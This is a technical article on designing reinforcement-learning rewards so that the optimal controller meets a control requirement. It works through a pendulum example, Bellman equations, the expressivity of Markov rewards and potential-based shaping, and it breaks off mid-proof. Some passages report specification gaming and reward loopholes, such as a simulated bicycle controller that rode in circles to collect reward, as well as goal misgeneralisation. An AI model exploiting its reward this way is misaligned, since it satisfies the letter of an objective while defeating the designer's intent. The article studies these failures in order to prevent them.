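# Designing reward functions so that the optimal policy meets a control requirement

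## Rewards, policies and requirements

Reinforcement learning builds a controller by trial and error. A designer defines a reward, a number that the controller earns at each step, and a learning algorithm adjusts the controller to increase the total. *Guaranteeing Control Requirements via Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (De Lellis, Coraggio and colleagues, 2023) lists attitude control, wind farms, self-driving cars and plasma regulation among the uses of reinforcement learning.

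Engineers usually start from a requirement, such as reaching a target before a deadline, settling with a small error, or never entering a dangerous state. A controller either meets the requirement or fails it, but its total reward is a sum, so it can earn a high total and still fail. Reward design for control means choosing the reward so that the controller with the highest total also meets the requirement.

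### A pendulum to be swung upright

In one control problem, a rod hangs from a motorised joint, and the controller has to swing it upright and keep it there. The *Pendulum* page in the documentation of Gymnasium, a library of test problems, describes a standard version. The *state* is the rod's angle θ (0 when upright, π when hanging) and its angular velocity ω. The *action* is a torque u between −2 and 2 newton-metres.

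Moens, in *Pendulum*, a tutorial that builds a similar simulator from scratch, gives the equations of motion. For a rod of 1 kg and 1 m, gravity of 10 m/s² and a time step of 0.05 seconds they reduce to

$$\omega' = \omega + 0.05\,(15\sin\theta + 3u), \qquad \theta' = \theta + 0.05\,\omega'$$

where the primes mark the next step. Gravity contributes 15 sin θ to the angular acceleration and the motor at most 6. So wherever the rod leans more than about 24 degrees from the vertical, the motor cannot hold it still, and a controller that starts from the hanging position has to rock the rod back and forth to build up speed.

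*Transition probabilities*, written P(s′ | s, a), give the chance of each next state s′ after action a in state s. In the simulator, one next state has probability 1, but on a real rig, gusts or a sticky bearing would spread the probability over several. A *policy* π is the controller's rule for picking an action in each state. Running it from a starting state produces a *trajectory*, the sequence of states and actions.

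The standard reward for this task is

$$r = -(\theta^2 + 0.1\,\omega^2 + 0.001\,u^2)$$

The reward ranges from −16.27 to 0, and the controller earns 0 only when the rod is upright and at rest with no torque applied. The reward is Markov, meaning that it depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. Implementations differ slightly in which state they use. Moens computes the reward from the state before the step, while De Lellis and colleagues compute it from the state after. Using the state after the step leaves out the starting state, which no policy can influence, and multiplies the weight of the angle and speed terms relative to the torque term by 1/γ, where γ is the discount factor.

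### Return, value and the optimal policy

The *return* is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory, with later rewards multiplied by powers of γ, a number between 0 and 1:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \cdots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{k} r_{k+1}$$

Discounting keeps the infinite sum of rewards finite and determines how much distant rewards count. With γ = 0.99, the value that De Lellis and colleagues use, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, and a reward 500 steps away has a weight of about 0.0066.

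A short return is easy to compute by hand. Let the rod lean 0.2 radians (11 degrees) from upright, at rest, and take γ = 0.9 so that the discounting shows. One policy pushes back with full torque, u = −2, and another applies no torque. Under full torque the speed after the first step is 0.05 × (15 sin 0.2 − 6) = −0.151, which brings the angle down to 0.2 − 0.05 × 0.151 = 0.1925. Carrying on in the same way, with Moens's convention for the reward:

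| Step | Weight | Full torque: θ, ω | Reward | No torque: θ, ω | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2000, 0 | −0.0440 | 0.2000, 0 | −0.0400 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.1925, −0.1510 | −0.0433 | 0.2075, 0.1490 | −0.0453 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.1771, −0.3075 | −0.0448 | 0.2226, 0.3035 | −0.0588 |
| Return | | | −0.119 | | −0.128 |

Full torque reduces the reward by 0.004 per step, so the idle policy still has the higher total reward after two steps, at −0.081 against −0.083. By the third step the falling rod has reversed the order, so choosing between the policies by their first reward would have picked the wrong one.

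The *value function* V^π(s) is the expected return from state s when the controller follows π from there on. The *action-value function* Q^π(s, a) is the expected return when the controller takes action a once in s and follows π afterwards. Since a return is one reward plus a discounted return from the next state, values obey the Bellman equation:

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\left(R(s,a,s')+\gamma V^{\pi}(s')\right)$$

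Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy picks action a in state s, and R is the reward. The same recursion applies to the table. Under full torque, the last two steps are worth −0.0433 + 0.9 × (−0.0448) = −0.0836, and the whole run is worth −0.0440 + 0.9 × (−0.0836) = −0.119.

An *optimal policy* has the highest expected return under the given reward. Its value function satisfies a version of the equation in which a maximum over actions replaces the average:

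$$V^{*}(s)=\max_a \sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\left(R(s,a,s')+\gamma V^{*}(s')\right)$$

A controller that always takes an action attaining this maximum is optimal, and there may be several such controllers.

A designer who knows P can solve this equation directly, without learning, at least when there are few states, as with the pendulum and its two state variables. Engineers turn to learning when they have no usable model of the plant (the machine under control), or when they have a simulator they can run but equations they cannot solve. They then use trial runs in place of the model. De Lellis and colleagues deliberately work without a model of the dynamics, to counter what they describe as a frequent argument that guarantees of stability and performance need an accurate one. Even with a model, a designer using optimal control must still choose what to maximise or minimise, but can impose a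 deadline as an explicit constraint and check the result by calculation.

### Intention, requirement, reward and learned policy

De Lellis and colleagues require the pendulum, starting at rest in the hanging position, to enter the goal region by step 500, the settling time, and stay there through step 1,000. The goal region contains every state whose distance from upright rest, √(θ² + ω²), is less than 0.42. A policy is acceptable if it meets this requirement.

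None of those numbers appears in the standard reward, and the reward can favor a controller that fails the requirement. Suppose, with γ = 0.99, that one controller lets the rod hang for 400 steps, then swings it up in 80 and holds it for good, which meets the requirement. A second controller swings the rod up in the first 80 steps but fails because it lets the rod slip just outside the goal region for a moment at step 700. Hanging motionless gives a reward of −π² ≈ −9.87 per step, so the first controller loses about 969 in discounted reward before it starts the swing. The second loses at most about 900 during its swing, even if it earns the worst possible reward throughout, and less than 10 more while holding the rod in the goal region. Its slip at step 700 has a weight below 0.001, so it still earns the higher return.

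This does not rule out the reward, since its optimal policy presumably swings the rod up promptly and keeps it up, which would meet the requirement. But training may not reach that policy, and a good return from any other policy is only weak evidence that it raises the rod by the deadline or keeps it up.

It helps to distinguish what the designer intends, the written requirement, the reward that training optimises, and the learned policy. Rudner and Toner (2021) describe three of these under other names in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a brief for policymakers. Their "ideal specification" is what the designer wants, such as for a robot to move a mug within a certain time without breaking anything. The "design specification" is the proxy objective built into the system, such as a formula with penalties for slowness and for misplacing the mug. The "revealed specification" is what the system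 actually does. Control engineering puts a written requirement between the ideal and the proxy, which is useful because an engineer can test it on any controller without knowing what reward produced it. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) make a related distinction between what the task is and how to express it to a learner, and they treat reward as an answer only to the second question.

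The *specification gap* is the difference between the intention and the requirement, and it arises when the requirement is wrong or incomplete. For example, the pendulum's requirement doesn't limit wear, so a controller that ruined the bearing within a week would still meet it.

The *reward gap* is the gap between the requirement and the reward. The error that occurs here is a misspecified reward, one whose optimal policy fails a sound requirement. *A Heuristic Approach for Performance Tuning in RL-based Quadrotor Control* (2026) calls the translation of settling time, overshoot and steady-state error into rewards "particularly challenging", because the designer has to reconcile maximising a cumulative sum with meeting specifications in time. Its remedy includes a reward made of two bell curves in a variable x, αe^(−δ_α x²) + βe^(−δ_β x²), where α influences the early response and β the steady-state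 accuracy. Intuition guides the tuning process. This may well produce a quadrotor that flies well, but the formula contains no deadline, and the designer can find out what settling time a given α yields only by training a policy and checking the result.

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define *specification gaming* as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. This can happen because the requirement left something out or because the reward has a loophole that the requirement lacks.

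The *training gap* lies between the reward and the learned policy. Even with a faultless reward, learning can fail. In the simplest case, training stops before it finds a good policy. DeepMind (2022) describes a subtler failure, *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system trained with a correct specification stays competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. For example, if a lamp hung directly above the pendulum in every training run, a camera-based controller might learn to point the rod at the lamp, and nobody would notice the error until the lamp was moved.

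The right repair for a fault depends on which gap caused it. Longer training can narrow the training gap, but if the reward is misspecified, it may only bring the learned policy closer to an optimal policy that doesn't meet the requirement.

Researchers also disagree, in effect, about which gaps a good reward should close. *RDA* (2026), a paper on automating reward design, defines the best reward as

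$$R^{*} \in \arg\max_{R}\; S(L(E,R),\,I)$$

where I is the designer's instruction, E the environment, L the learning algorithm and S a score for how well the resulting policy follows the instruction. The score falls on the learned policy. This merges the reward gap with the training gap, and a reward that is best for one algorithm may be poor for another. Theorems about optimal policies deal with the reward gap alone. They hold whatever the learner, but an engineer can rely on them only so far as the learner gets close to the optimum, or has some other way to check what it found.

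### The two jobs of a reward

Abel and colleagues, following earlier work by Sorg, note that a reward can define the task and can also provide the "bread crumbs" that let an agent learn it efficiently. These two purposes can conflict. A reward of 1 inside the goal region and 0 elsewhere is a simple way to specify where the pendulum should be, but a learner that starts by trying random torques on a hanging rod will rarely reach that region. Until it does, every policy it tries has a return of zero. The thesis *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) describes how such sparse rewards slow learning and presents reward design as replacing a sparse reward with a more informative one. The −θ² term in the standard pendulum reward is informative in this sense because any gain in height immediately increases the reward.

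Shaping rewards, which guide the learner towards the goal, can lead to behaviour the designer did not want. *NFQ2.0* (2025), which revisits the old benchmark of balancing a pole on a moving cart, recommends in principle a plain time-optimal cost without shaping rewards if the aim is to reach the target area as fast as possible, because it introduces no other bias. After trials of learning without shaping rewards, however, it advises against using this cost directly in practical applications, at least when learning from scratch. One alternative it tries is adding a single successful episode from a known good policy to the initial training data, which guides the learner without changing the reward.

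Rules of thumb for reward design in stabilisation control come largely from optimal control, and they do not always carry over to learning. *Sufficiency of Zeroth-Order Reward Shaping for Policy Gradient in Stabilization Control* (2026) examines velocity terms in the reward, such as the pendulum's 0.1ω². Classical gradient-based trajectory optimisation needs these terms, but policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy's parameters in the direction that raises its estimated return, solved varied stabilisation problems without them. Training became more sensitive to its settings and more likely to fail as the scale of the velocity terms grew.

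"Reward shaping" can mean designing a reward so that its optimal policy meets the requirement, or modifying a reward to help training reach the optimal policy. *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2024), a survey, uses the second sense, defining shaping as modifying the reward to improve learning without altering the optimal policy. Adding an arbitrary reward may change the optimal policy, but adding properly discounted differences of a potential function, which assigns a number to each state, does not.

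De Lellis and colleagues use "reward shaping" to mean altering the reward in order to change the optimal policy, which is nearly the opposite of shaping that preserves it. They note that earlier work mostly shaped rewards so that learning would need fewer samples. Their method addresses the reward gap by adding one correction for being inside the goal region and another for leaving it. The corrections are sized so that the optimal policy meets the control requirement, provided that some policy can earn a high enough return.

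*Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control* (2025) also shapes the reward in this second sense, to reach a target in minimum time without violating constraints. Suppose a controller collects a bonus α on arrival at step T, discounted to αγ^T at the start. Arriving at least one step sooner gains at least αγ^(t_max)(1 − γ), where t_max is the longest time allowed. If the combined difference in the other reward terms can never cancel that gain, earlier arrival always means a higher return, and the optimal policy is the fastest one that respects the constraints.

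With γ = 0.99, t_max = 500 and α = 1,000, the margin is only about 0.066 over the entire trajectory, while the standard pendulum reward gives a penalty of 9.87 for a single step of hanging still. To allow for differences in return as large as 987, the total discounted penalty for hanging still forever, α would have to be about 15 million. De Lellis and colleagues acknowledge that corrections much larger than the original reward can make learning harder, especially with deep neural networks, because the learner may receive rare, huge signals and little in between.

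## Stating the requirement and checking that a reward can express it

In a simulator without randomness, the pendulum's requirement is simple to check because a deterministic policy produces only one trajectory from the hanging position, which either passes or fails. On a real rig with gusts, the same policy produces a different trajectory on every run, and some may pass while others fail. Before looking for a reward, the designer has to decide how often the controller may fail and from which starting states it must succeed.

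### Every run, a share of runs, or an average

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) sets out seven ways to write a safety requirement. The formulations differ mainly in whether the requirement must hold on every trajectory, with a given probability or on average, and in whether it covers a whole run or each step separately.

The choice of measure can reverse a comparison between two controllers. Suppose a drone has to keep out of a no-fly zone. Controller A enters the zone on 1 flight in 100 and stays for 50 steps, so it spends 0.5 steps per flight there on average. Controller B enters on 30 flights in 100 and stays for one step each time, an average of 0.3 steps per flight. A is better if the requirement limits the probability of entering the zone, and B is better if it limits the average time spent there. Both fail if every flight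 must stay out.

Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, draw this distinction in work on a humanoid robot and a small drone. Robotics requirements are often probabilities, such as the chance of a collision during an episode, whereas a common approach to safe learning limits the expected total of some cost. The two are not equivalent, but they connect in one direction. Every run that enters the zone spends at least one step there, which gives an inequality that, as Wachi and colleagues report, Ono and colleagues used in 2015 to replace a limit on the probability with a more cautious one on the average:

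$$\Pr(\text{the run ever enters the zone}) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[\text{number of steps in the zone}]$$

A designer who limits the average to 0.01 therefore also limits the probability to 0.01. Limiting the average also rejects controller A, even though its probability of entering is exactly 0.01. The guarantee no longer holds if the steps are discounted. With γ = 0.99, a visit at step 500 counts as only 0.0066, so a controller that enters the zone on every flight, but only for step 500, would pass a discounted limit of 0.01.

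### Starting states, and whether any controller can comply

De Lellis and colleagues test their pendulum from one starting state. Abel and colleagues also judge a policy by its value at a single start state. A single start state can also represent random starts, because the designer can add an artificial first state that leads to the real start states with the right probabilities.

A policy's value at the start state does not depend on what it would do in states it never reaches. In one of Abel and colleagues' examples, the only acceptable policy takes action 2 in the start state and action 1 in a second state that the controller never visits, so no reward can give this policy a higher starting value than the policy that takes action 2 in both states. If a gust could knock the controller into the second state, the designer should include starts from that state in the requirement.

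Some requirements are impossible for any controller to meet. For example, the pendulum's motor is too weak to hold the rod still at 30 degrees from upright. If a designer rewarded closeness to that position, training would still produce a controller, and the designer could not tell from its return alone that the target was impossible.

For requirements on every run, Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, give a way to check. They count units of damage and look for a controller that never suffers more than Δ units in a run. Let k\*(s, a) be the smallest damage budget that is sure to suffice if the controller takes action a in state s and acts as carefully as possible afterwards. Then

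$$k^{*}(s,a)=\max_{s'\,:\,P(s'\mid s,a)>0}\Big[d(s,a,s')+\min_{a'}k^{*}(s',a')\Big]$$

where d is 1 if the step to s′ can cause damage and 0 if it cannot. The maximum runs over every next state that is possible at all, so a rare bad outcome counts in full. If the designer starts with 0 everywhere and applies the equation repeatedly, the values converge to k\*.

Suppose a robot can drive from a yard to a loading dock by a ramp, where it scrapes something on 1 trip in 100, or by a road, where it never does. At the dock it always scrapes the wall once while turning, and then the job ends. The road therefore needs a budget of 0 + 1 = 1 scrape. The ramp needs 1 + 1 = 2, because the budget has to cover the scrape that might happen on the way. With a budget of 0 no controller can comply, and with a budget of 1 the robot has to take the road.

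### The condition for making exactly the acceptable policies optimal

Once the designer knows that acceptable policies exist, the strictest demand on a reward is that it make all of them, and no others, optimal from every state. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, give the exact condition under which such a reward exists. Each state s must have a non-empty list of permitted actions o(s), such that a policy is acceptable if and only if it always picks from the list. The controller's choice in one state therefore never affects what it may do in another.

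The proof has two directions, and both are short when there are finitely many states and actions.

If the requirement lists the allowed actions in each state, a reward of 0 for listed actions and −1 for all others expresses it. A policy that takes only listed actions has a return of 0 from every state, and no policy can do better. A policy with any chance of taking an unlisted action in some state has a negative expected return from that state, so it is not optimal there.

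*From a reward to lists.* Take any Markov reward, and let Q\*(s, a) be the expected return from taking a once in s and acting optimally afterwards. Put on the list o(s) the actions with the highest Q\*(s, a), which is V\*(s). If π is optimal, then

$$V^{*}(s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,Q^{*}(s,a)$$

An average can equal the maximum only if every action with positive probability attains that maximum, so π picks only from the list. Conversely, suppose that π picks only from the list. The equation above then holds for π as well, and writing out Q\* turns it into

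$$V^{*}(s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\left(R(s,a,s')+\gamma V^{*}(s')\right)$$

This is the Bellman equation for π, with V\* in place of V^π. The equation has only one solution. If D is the largest difference between two solutions, the equation gives D ≤ γD, so D = 0. Therefore V^π = V\*, and π is optimal.

Requirements of the form "never" tend to fit this condition. Castellano and colleagues prove that once the controller keeps track of its remaining budget k, the complying policies are exactly those that avoid every action with k\*(s, a) > k. That is a list of permitted actions for each combination of state and budget. (Where the budget is already too small for any action, the designer can permit everything, since a complying controller never gets there.)

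Requirements that something happen eventually often can't be expressed as lists of allowed moves. Suppose a robot in either of two rooms can go to the exit or to the other room, and it has to leave eventually. Going to the other room is fine if the robot leaves from there, so the lists would have to allow that move in both rooms. But a policy that makes the move in both rooms goes back and forth forever.

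The condition also rules out rewards that require randomness. Skalse and Abate give the example of a player who should choose rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. Any reward that makes this policy optimal also makes it optimal to always choose rock.

### A two-state task that no reward expresses

Abel and colleagues' best-known counterexample has two states and two actions, and the requirement is to take a different action in each state. The policy π₁₂ takes action 1 in the first state and action 2 in the second, and the other subscripts work the same way. So π₁₂ and π₂₁ are acceptable, and π₁₁ and π₂₂ are not.

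To see the problem in numbers, let either action move the controller to the other state, and let γ = 0.9. Call the rewards for the two actions x₁ and x₂ in the first state, and y₁ and y₂ in the second. A controller that starts in the first state and follows π_ij collects

$$V_{ij}=x_i+0.9\,y_j+0.81\,x_i+\dots=\frac{x_i+0.9\,y_j}{0.19}$$

The sum V₁₂ + V₂₁ contains each of the four rewards once, and so does V₁₁ + V₂₂, with the same weights. Therefore

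$$V_{12}+V_{21}=V_{11}+V_{22}$$

If some reward makes π₁₂ and π₂₁ optimal, both with value V\*, then the values of the other two policies must add up to 2V\*. Neither can exceed V\*, so both equal V\*. Any reward that makes "a different action in each state" optimal therefore also makes "the same action in both" optimal. Abel and colleagues add that no other choice of transitions or discount factor removes the problem.

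### Finding a reward by linear programming

For a particular plant and a particular set of acceptable policies, Abel and colleagues find a suitable reward, or show that none exists, with a linear program. This is an optimisation problem in which the objective and the constraints are all linear, and standard software solves it quickly. The method works because a policy's value is linear in the rewards. Let ρ^π(s, a) be the discounted number of times that π takes action a in state s, counted from the start state. Then

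$$V^{\pi}(s_0)=\sum_{s,a}\rho^{\pi}(s,a)\,R(s,a)$$

In the two-state example, π₁₂ takes action 1 in the first state 1/0.19 = 5.26 times and action 2 in the second state 0.9/0.19 = 4.74 times, after discounting. For policies that do not randomise, the procedure is:

1. List the *fringe*, meaning every unacceptable policy that differs from some acceptable one in exactly one state.
2. Compute the visit counts ρ of all acceptable policies and all fringe policies.
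3. Require all acceptable policies to have the same value.
4. Require every fringe policy to have a value at least ε lower.
5. Choose the rewards, within a fixed range, that make ε as large as possible. If ε is positive, these rewards make exactly the acceptable policies optimal. If it is not, no Markov reward does.

The program can leave out unacceptable policies that are not on the fringe. One can turn any policy into an optimal one by changing the action in one state at a time, without ever lowering the value. Starting from an acceptable policy, these changes never lead out of the acceptable set, because the first policy outside it would be a fringe policy, which is worse. So some acceptable policy is optimal. A path to it from any unacceptable policy has to cross the fringe, so the unacceptable policy is no better than some fringe policy and is therefore worse than every acceptable policy.

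In the two-state example, the fringe consists of π₁₁ and π₂₂. Without the common factor of 1/0.19, step 4 requires x₂ + ε ≤ x₁, so that π₂₂ is worse than π₁₂, and 0.9y₁ + ε ≤ 0.9y₂, so that π₁₁ is worse than π₁₂. Adding these gives x₂ + 0.9y₁ + 2ε ≤ x₁ + 0.9y₂. But step 3 makes x₂ + 0.9y₁ equal to x₁ + 0.9y₂, so ε cannot be positive.

The running time grows only polynomially with the size of the input, but the input includes the transition probabilities and a list of every acceptable policy. If a designer divided the pendulum's angle and speed into 100 values each and allowed five torques, they would have to sort 5^10,000 policies into acceptable and unacceptable. The program is useful for studying small cases, but I doubt anyone could run it on a real plant.

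### Asking only that acceptable policies beat the rest

A weaker demand is that acceptable policies have higher values than unacceptable ones, though the acceptable policies may differ in value. Suppose a drone flies through two gaps. At each gap it can fly slowly, with no risk, or fast, with a 1% chance of crashing, and the requirement limits the probability of a crash to 1% per flight. Flying fast at one gap is acceptable, but flying fast at both raises the probability of a crash to 1 − 0.99² = 1.99%.

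No reward can make exactly the three acceptable policies optimal, because "fast" would have to be optimal at both gaps, and flying fast twice would then be optimal too. But a reward of −1 for a crash, without discounting, gives a value of 0 for flying slowly throughout, −0.01 for flying fast once and −0.0199 for flying fast twice, so the acceptable policies are those with a value of at least −0.01. The optimal policy is one of them, and a learner that falls slightly short of it may still learn another acceptable policy. Abel and colleagues use a task with the same structure, in which only one of four policies is unacceptable, to prove that a reward can sometimes give every acceptable policy a higher value than any unacceptable one even when no reward can make exactly the acceptable policies optimal.

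*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) gives the exact condition for separating the two groups with one reward and one threshold. Each policy's visit counts define a point, and a group's convex hull is the smallest convex region that contains all its points. A suitable reward exists if and only if the two hulls do not overlap. In the two-state example, the midpoint between π₁₂ and π₂₁ is also the midpoint between π₁₁ and π₂₂, so the hulls overlap and no reward can meet even the weaker demand.

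Miura handles that example with two limits instead. If each use of action 2 earns 1, then π₁₁ scores 0, π₁₂ scores 4.74, π₂₁ scores 5.26 and π₂₂ scores 10. The acceptable policies are those that score between 2 and 8. Satisfying these two constraints is a different problem from maximising a reward.

Abel and colleagues also estimated how often random tasks are expressible. Their standard plant had four states, three actions and γ = 0.95. They varied the number of states and actions, the discount factor, the randomness of the transitions, the number of acceptable policies and how much those policies differed. For each setting, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies, usually two per set, and ran the linear program on every set.

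In nearly every setting some tasks were inexpressible, and the weaker demand could be met clearly more often than the stricter one. The share of expressible tasks fell as the sets grew, and fell most sharply as the policies in a set became less alike. The free-choice condition explains why. When two policies differ in more than one state, a controller can mix their actions to produce new policies, and a reward that makes the original two optimal makes the mixtures optimal as well. These shares do not estimate how often a real requirement would be inexpressible, because engineers do not draw requirements at random.

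*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) treats reward as a notation whose meaning is the preference among policies that it expresses. It restates a 2023 theorem by Bowling and colleagues, which shows that Markov rewards can represent exactly the preferences that satisfy the four classical axioms of expected utility and a fifth, temporal γ-indifference. Skalse and Abate consider axioms of this type difficult to use in practice. A designer with a concrete requirement will probably find it easier to look for a list of permitted actions.

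### One reward for several plants

A designer may want the same reward to work on several plants, such as a simulator and the real machine. If the designer can list the plants, Abel and colleagues' method still applies, with the constraints for all of them in one linear program. But they prove that even when a task can be expressed on each plant separately, there may be no single reward that expresses it on all of them.

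In their example, the controller moves at random from the start state to state 1 or state 2, and the acceptable policies take action 1 in state 1 and action 2 in state 2. On the first plant, action 1 keeps the controller in its current state and action 2 switches it to the other. An acceptable controller therefore settles in state 1, and a reward of 1 in state 1 and −1 in state 2 expresses the task. On the second plant, the actions have the opposite effects, so an acceptable controller settles in state 2 and the designer has to reverse the rewards.

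The proof covers only rewards that depend on the state alone, although Abel and colleagues suspect that similar cases exist for other Markov rewards. This particular conflict disappears if the reward can depend on the action. A reward of 0 for the permitted action and −1 for the other works on both plants, because it does not depend on the transitions. However, control rewards are mostly based on the state, such as the pendulum's angle and speed. Meeting a requirement such as "upright by step 500" also takes different actions with a heavy rod than with a light one.

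### Adding memory to the state

"Always move in the same direction" is another task that Abel and colleagues show to be inexpressible on a grid. It has four acceptable policies, one for each direction. A reward that made all four optimal would make every direction optimal in each cell, so the controller could zigzag and still be optimal.

The task becomes expressible if the state also records the direction of the first move. The agent may move in any of the four directions at the start, but only in the recorded direction afterwards, so a reward of −1 for any other move is enough. Adding the record increases the number of states in a 10 × 10 grid from 100 to 401, with four for each cell plus one for the start.

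Castellano and colleagues' damage budget is also a form of memory. In their example, a controller can go left, which earns a reward, causes one unit of damage and leaves it where it was, or go right, which ends the run. With a budget of Δ, the best plan is to go left Δ times and then right. A policy based only on position can't track how many times the controller has gone left, so the only such policy that is certain to stay within the budget goes right at once and earns the least. Adding the remaining budget to the state makes the best plan possible and multiplies the number of states by Δ + 1. Recording the full history would require far more states, since the number of possible histories grows exponentially with time.

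A clock can do the same for the robot that has to leave the building. If the designer sets a deadline and adds the time remaining to the state, the permitted actions are those after which the robot can still reach the exit in time, so it can no longer go back and forth for ever. But for the pendulum's 1,000-step run, a clock would multiply the number of states by about 1,000. A learner may need much more data to cover the larger space, and the engineer has to build the memory into both the simulator and the deployed controller. Designers can keep the memory small with reward machines, automata that *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes as holding just enough memory to make a reward Markov again.

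### Requirements about risk

A designer may prefer a controller that reliably collects a total reward of 5 to one that collects 11 half the time and nothing otherwise, even though the second averages 5.5. Economists usually model this preference by maximising the expected value of a concave function of the total, such as its square root. The first controller then scores √5 ≈ 2.24 and the second scores 0.5 × √11 ≈ 1.66.

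Skalse and Abate show that rewriting the reward at each step cannot produce the same effect when γ is at least 0.5. If two Markov rewards rank all trajectories in the same order, then the return under one is a rescaled and shifted copy of the return under the other. The square root and the other standard risk-averse functions do not simply rescale and shift the return. Skalse and Abate also prove that a Markov reward can combine several objectives only as a weighted sum.

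A simple version of the argument takes three state–action pairs. Let a have the lowest reward and b the highest, and scale the first reward function so that these are 0 and 1. Let c have a reward r in between. Repeating c for ever gives a return of r/(1 − γ). When γ is at least 0.5, some sequence of a's and b's has exactly the same return, much as some string of binary digits equals any given number between 0 and 1. The second reward function, R₂, has to rank these two trajectories as equal too, which forces

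$$R_2(c)=(1-r)\,R_2(a)+r\,R_2(b)$$

So R₂ is a straight-line function of the first reward, and cannot bend it into a concave shape.

The theorem covers every conceivable sequence of states and actions. Many of these sequences are impossible on a particular plant, so a rewritten reward may work there, but the designer would need to know the plant in detail and the reward might fail on another one. Adding memory to the state is again a more general fix. If the state records the total so far, the reward at each step can be the increase in the total's square root. Over a finite run without discounting, these rewards add up to the square root of the final total.

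### Requirements about what the controller could do

Some requirements concern what the controller can do, such as "always be able to return to the start state". The controller never has to return, but it must not enter a state from which it can't. Skalse and Abate call such tasks *modal*.

On any one known plant, an ordinary reward can express a modal task. For instance, the designer can penalize every state from which return is impossible. But Skalse and Abate prove that, except in trivial cases, no single reward expresses the task on all plants, because the transitions determine which states must be penalized. For example, a drone might need to always have enough charge to fly home. The designer could compute a minimum charge for each position, but a stronger headwind would make all of those minimums too low.

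This is a problem because modal requirements are most attractive when the designer is unsure about the plant. A controller that avoids states from which it could quickly reach danger has some margin if the simulator was slightly wrong, whereas one that only avoids danger may have none. Skalse and Abate sketch a learner that estimates, during training, how well it could return from each state and uses that estimate in its reward, but they leave building and testing it to future work.

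### Rewarding a policy that the designer already knows

A plant needs only one controller, so a designer may not mind if a reward makes some acceptable policies suboptimal. Expressing a requirement is then almost trivial. The designer can choose any acceptable deterministic policy π that depends only on the current state, and set the reward to 0 for the action π(s) and −1 for any other. This makes π the only policy that is optimal from every state. The same method works even for the two-state task, where the designer can reward π₁₂ and ignore π₂₁.

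But writing this reward requires knowing the right action in every state, and a designer who knows that can program the policy directly, without any training. The existence of such a reward is therefore little help to someone who knows the requirement but not the policy.

The reward is also a poor guide for a learner that doesn't reach the optimal policy. Suppose π swings the pendulum up with full torque and balances it. One learned policy applies 1% less torque than π at every step, and presumably still swings the rod up and balances it. Another copies π until the rod is nearly upright, then applies no torque and lets it fall. With γ = 0.99, the first policy loses 1 at every step, for a return of −100. The second loses 1 only when the rod is near the top, so it has a higher return even though it never balances the rod.

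For this reason, Skalse and Abate mostly study whether a reward ranks all policies correctly, not only whether its optimum is right. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, do the same because training often cannot find an optimal policy. They compared 17 ways of specifying an objective, including Markov rewards, reward machines and temporal logic, and concluded that none could express everything the others could and also be easily optimised with current techniques.

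## Which added rewards change the best policy

Adding rewards to a sound reward function can speed up training, but it can also change which policy is optimal. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a controller to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not punish it for riding away. The controller rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, because it earned reward on the part of each lap that approached the goal and was not penalized on the rest.

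The same fault occurs in a small loop, simplified from an example in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. A controller can move from A to B to C and back to A, or leave from C for a goal with a reward of 100. Every other move has a reward of −1, and there is no discounting. To encourage forward movement, the designer adds a bonus of 3 to each of the moves from A to B and from B to C. A lap now earns 2 + 2 − 1 = 3, so going round once more before leaving for the goal always earns more than leaving immediately.

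The designer can fix this by penalizing the return to A. Suppose A, B and C have potentials 0, 3 and 6, and the reward added for each move is the change in potential. The forward moves still add 3 each, but the return from C to A subtracts 6. With the original reward of −1 per move, a lap totals 2 + 2 − 7 = −3, the same as before the designer added anything.

With discounting, the bonus must be γ times the new potential, minus the old one. For γ = 0.9 the three bonuses are 2.7, 2.4 and −6, and their discounted sum from the start of the lap is 2.7 + 0.9 × 2.4 − 0.81 × 6 = 0. Plain differences would give 3 + 0.9 × 3 − 0.81 × 6 = 0.84 per lap, because the −6 comes last and is discounted most.

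Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, deliberately reproduced the flaw in the bicycle's reward. Their controller had to cross a 9 × 9 grid through a single opening in a barrier. They rewarded it for every reduction in its straight-line distance to the goal but did not penalize increases. It failed to learn the task in all 20 training runs and went in loops in almost every test episode. When they used the same distances but gave the reward as discounted potential differences, the controller learned the task in 17 of 20 runs.

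### Why potential differences are safe

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that the cancellation works on every plant and for every potential function. Take γ below 1, a bounded Φ and runs that never end. Add to the reward R the term

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Then a policy is optimal under R + F if and only if it is optimal under R.

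The proof starts from the Bellman equation for the optimal action values:

$$Q^{*}(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\Big(R(s,a,s')+\gamma\max_{a'}Q^{*}(s',a')\Big)$$

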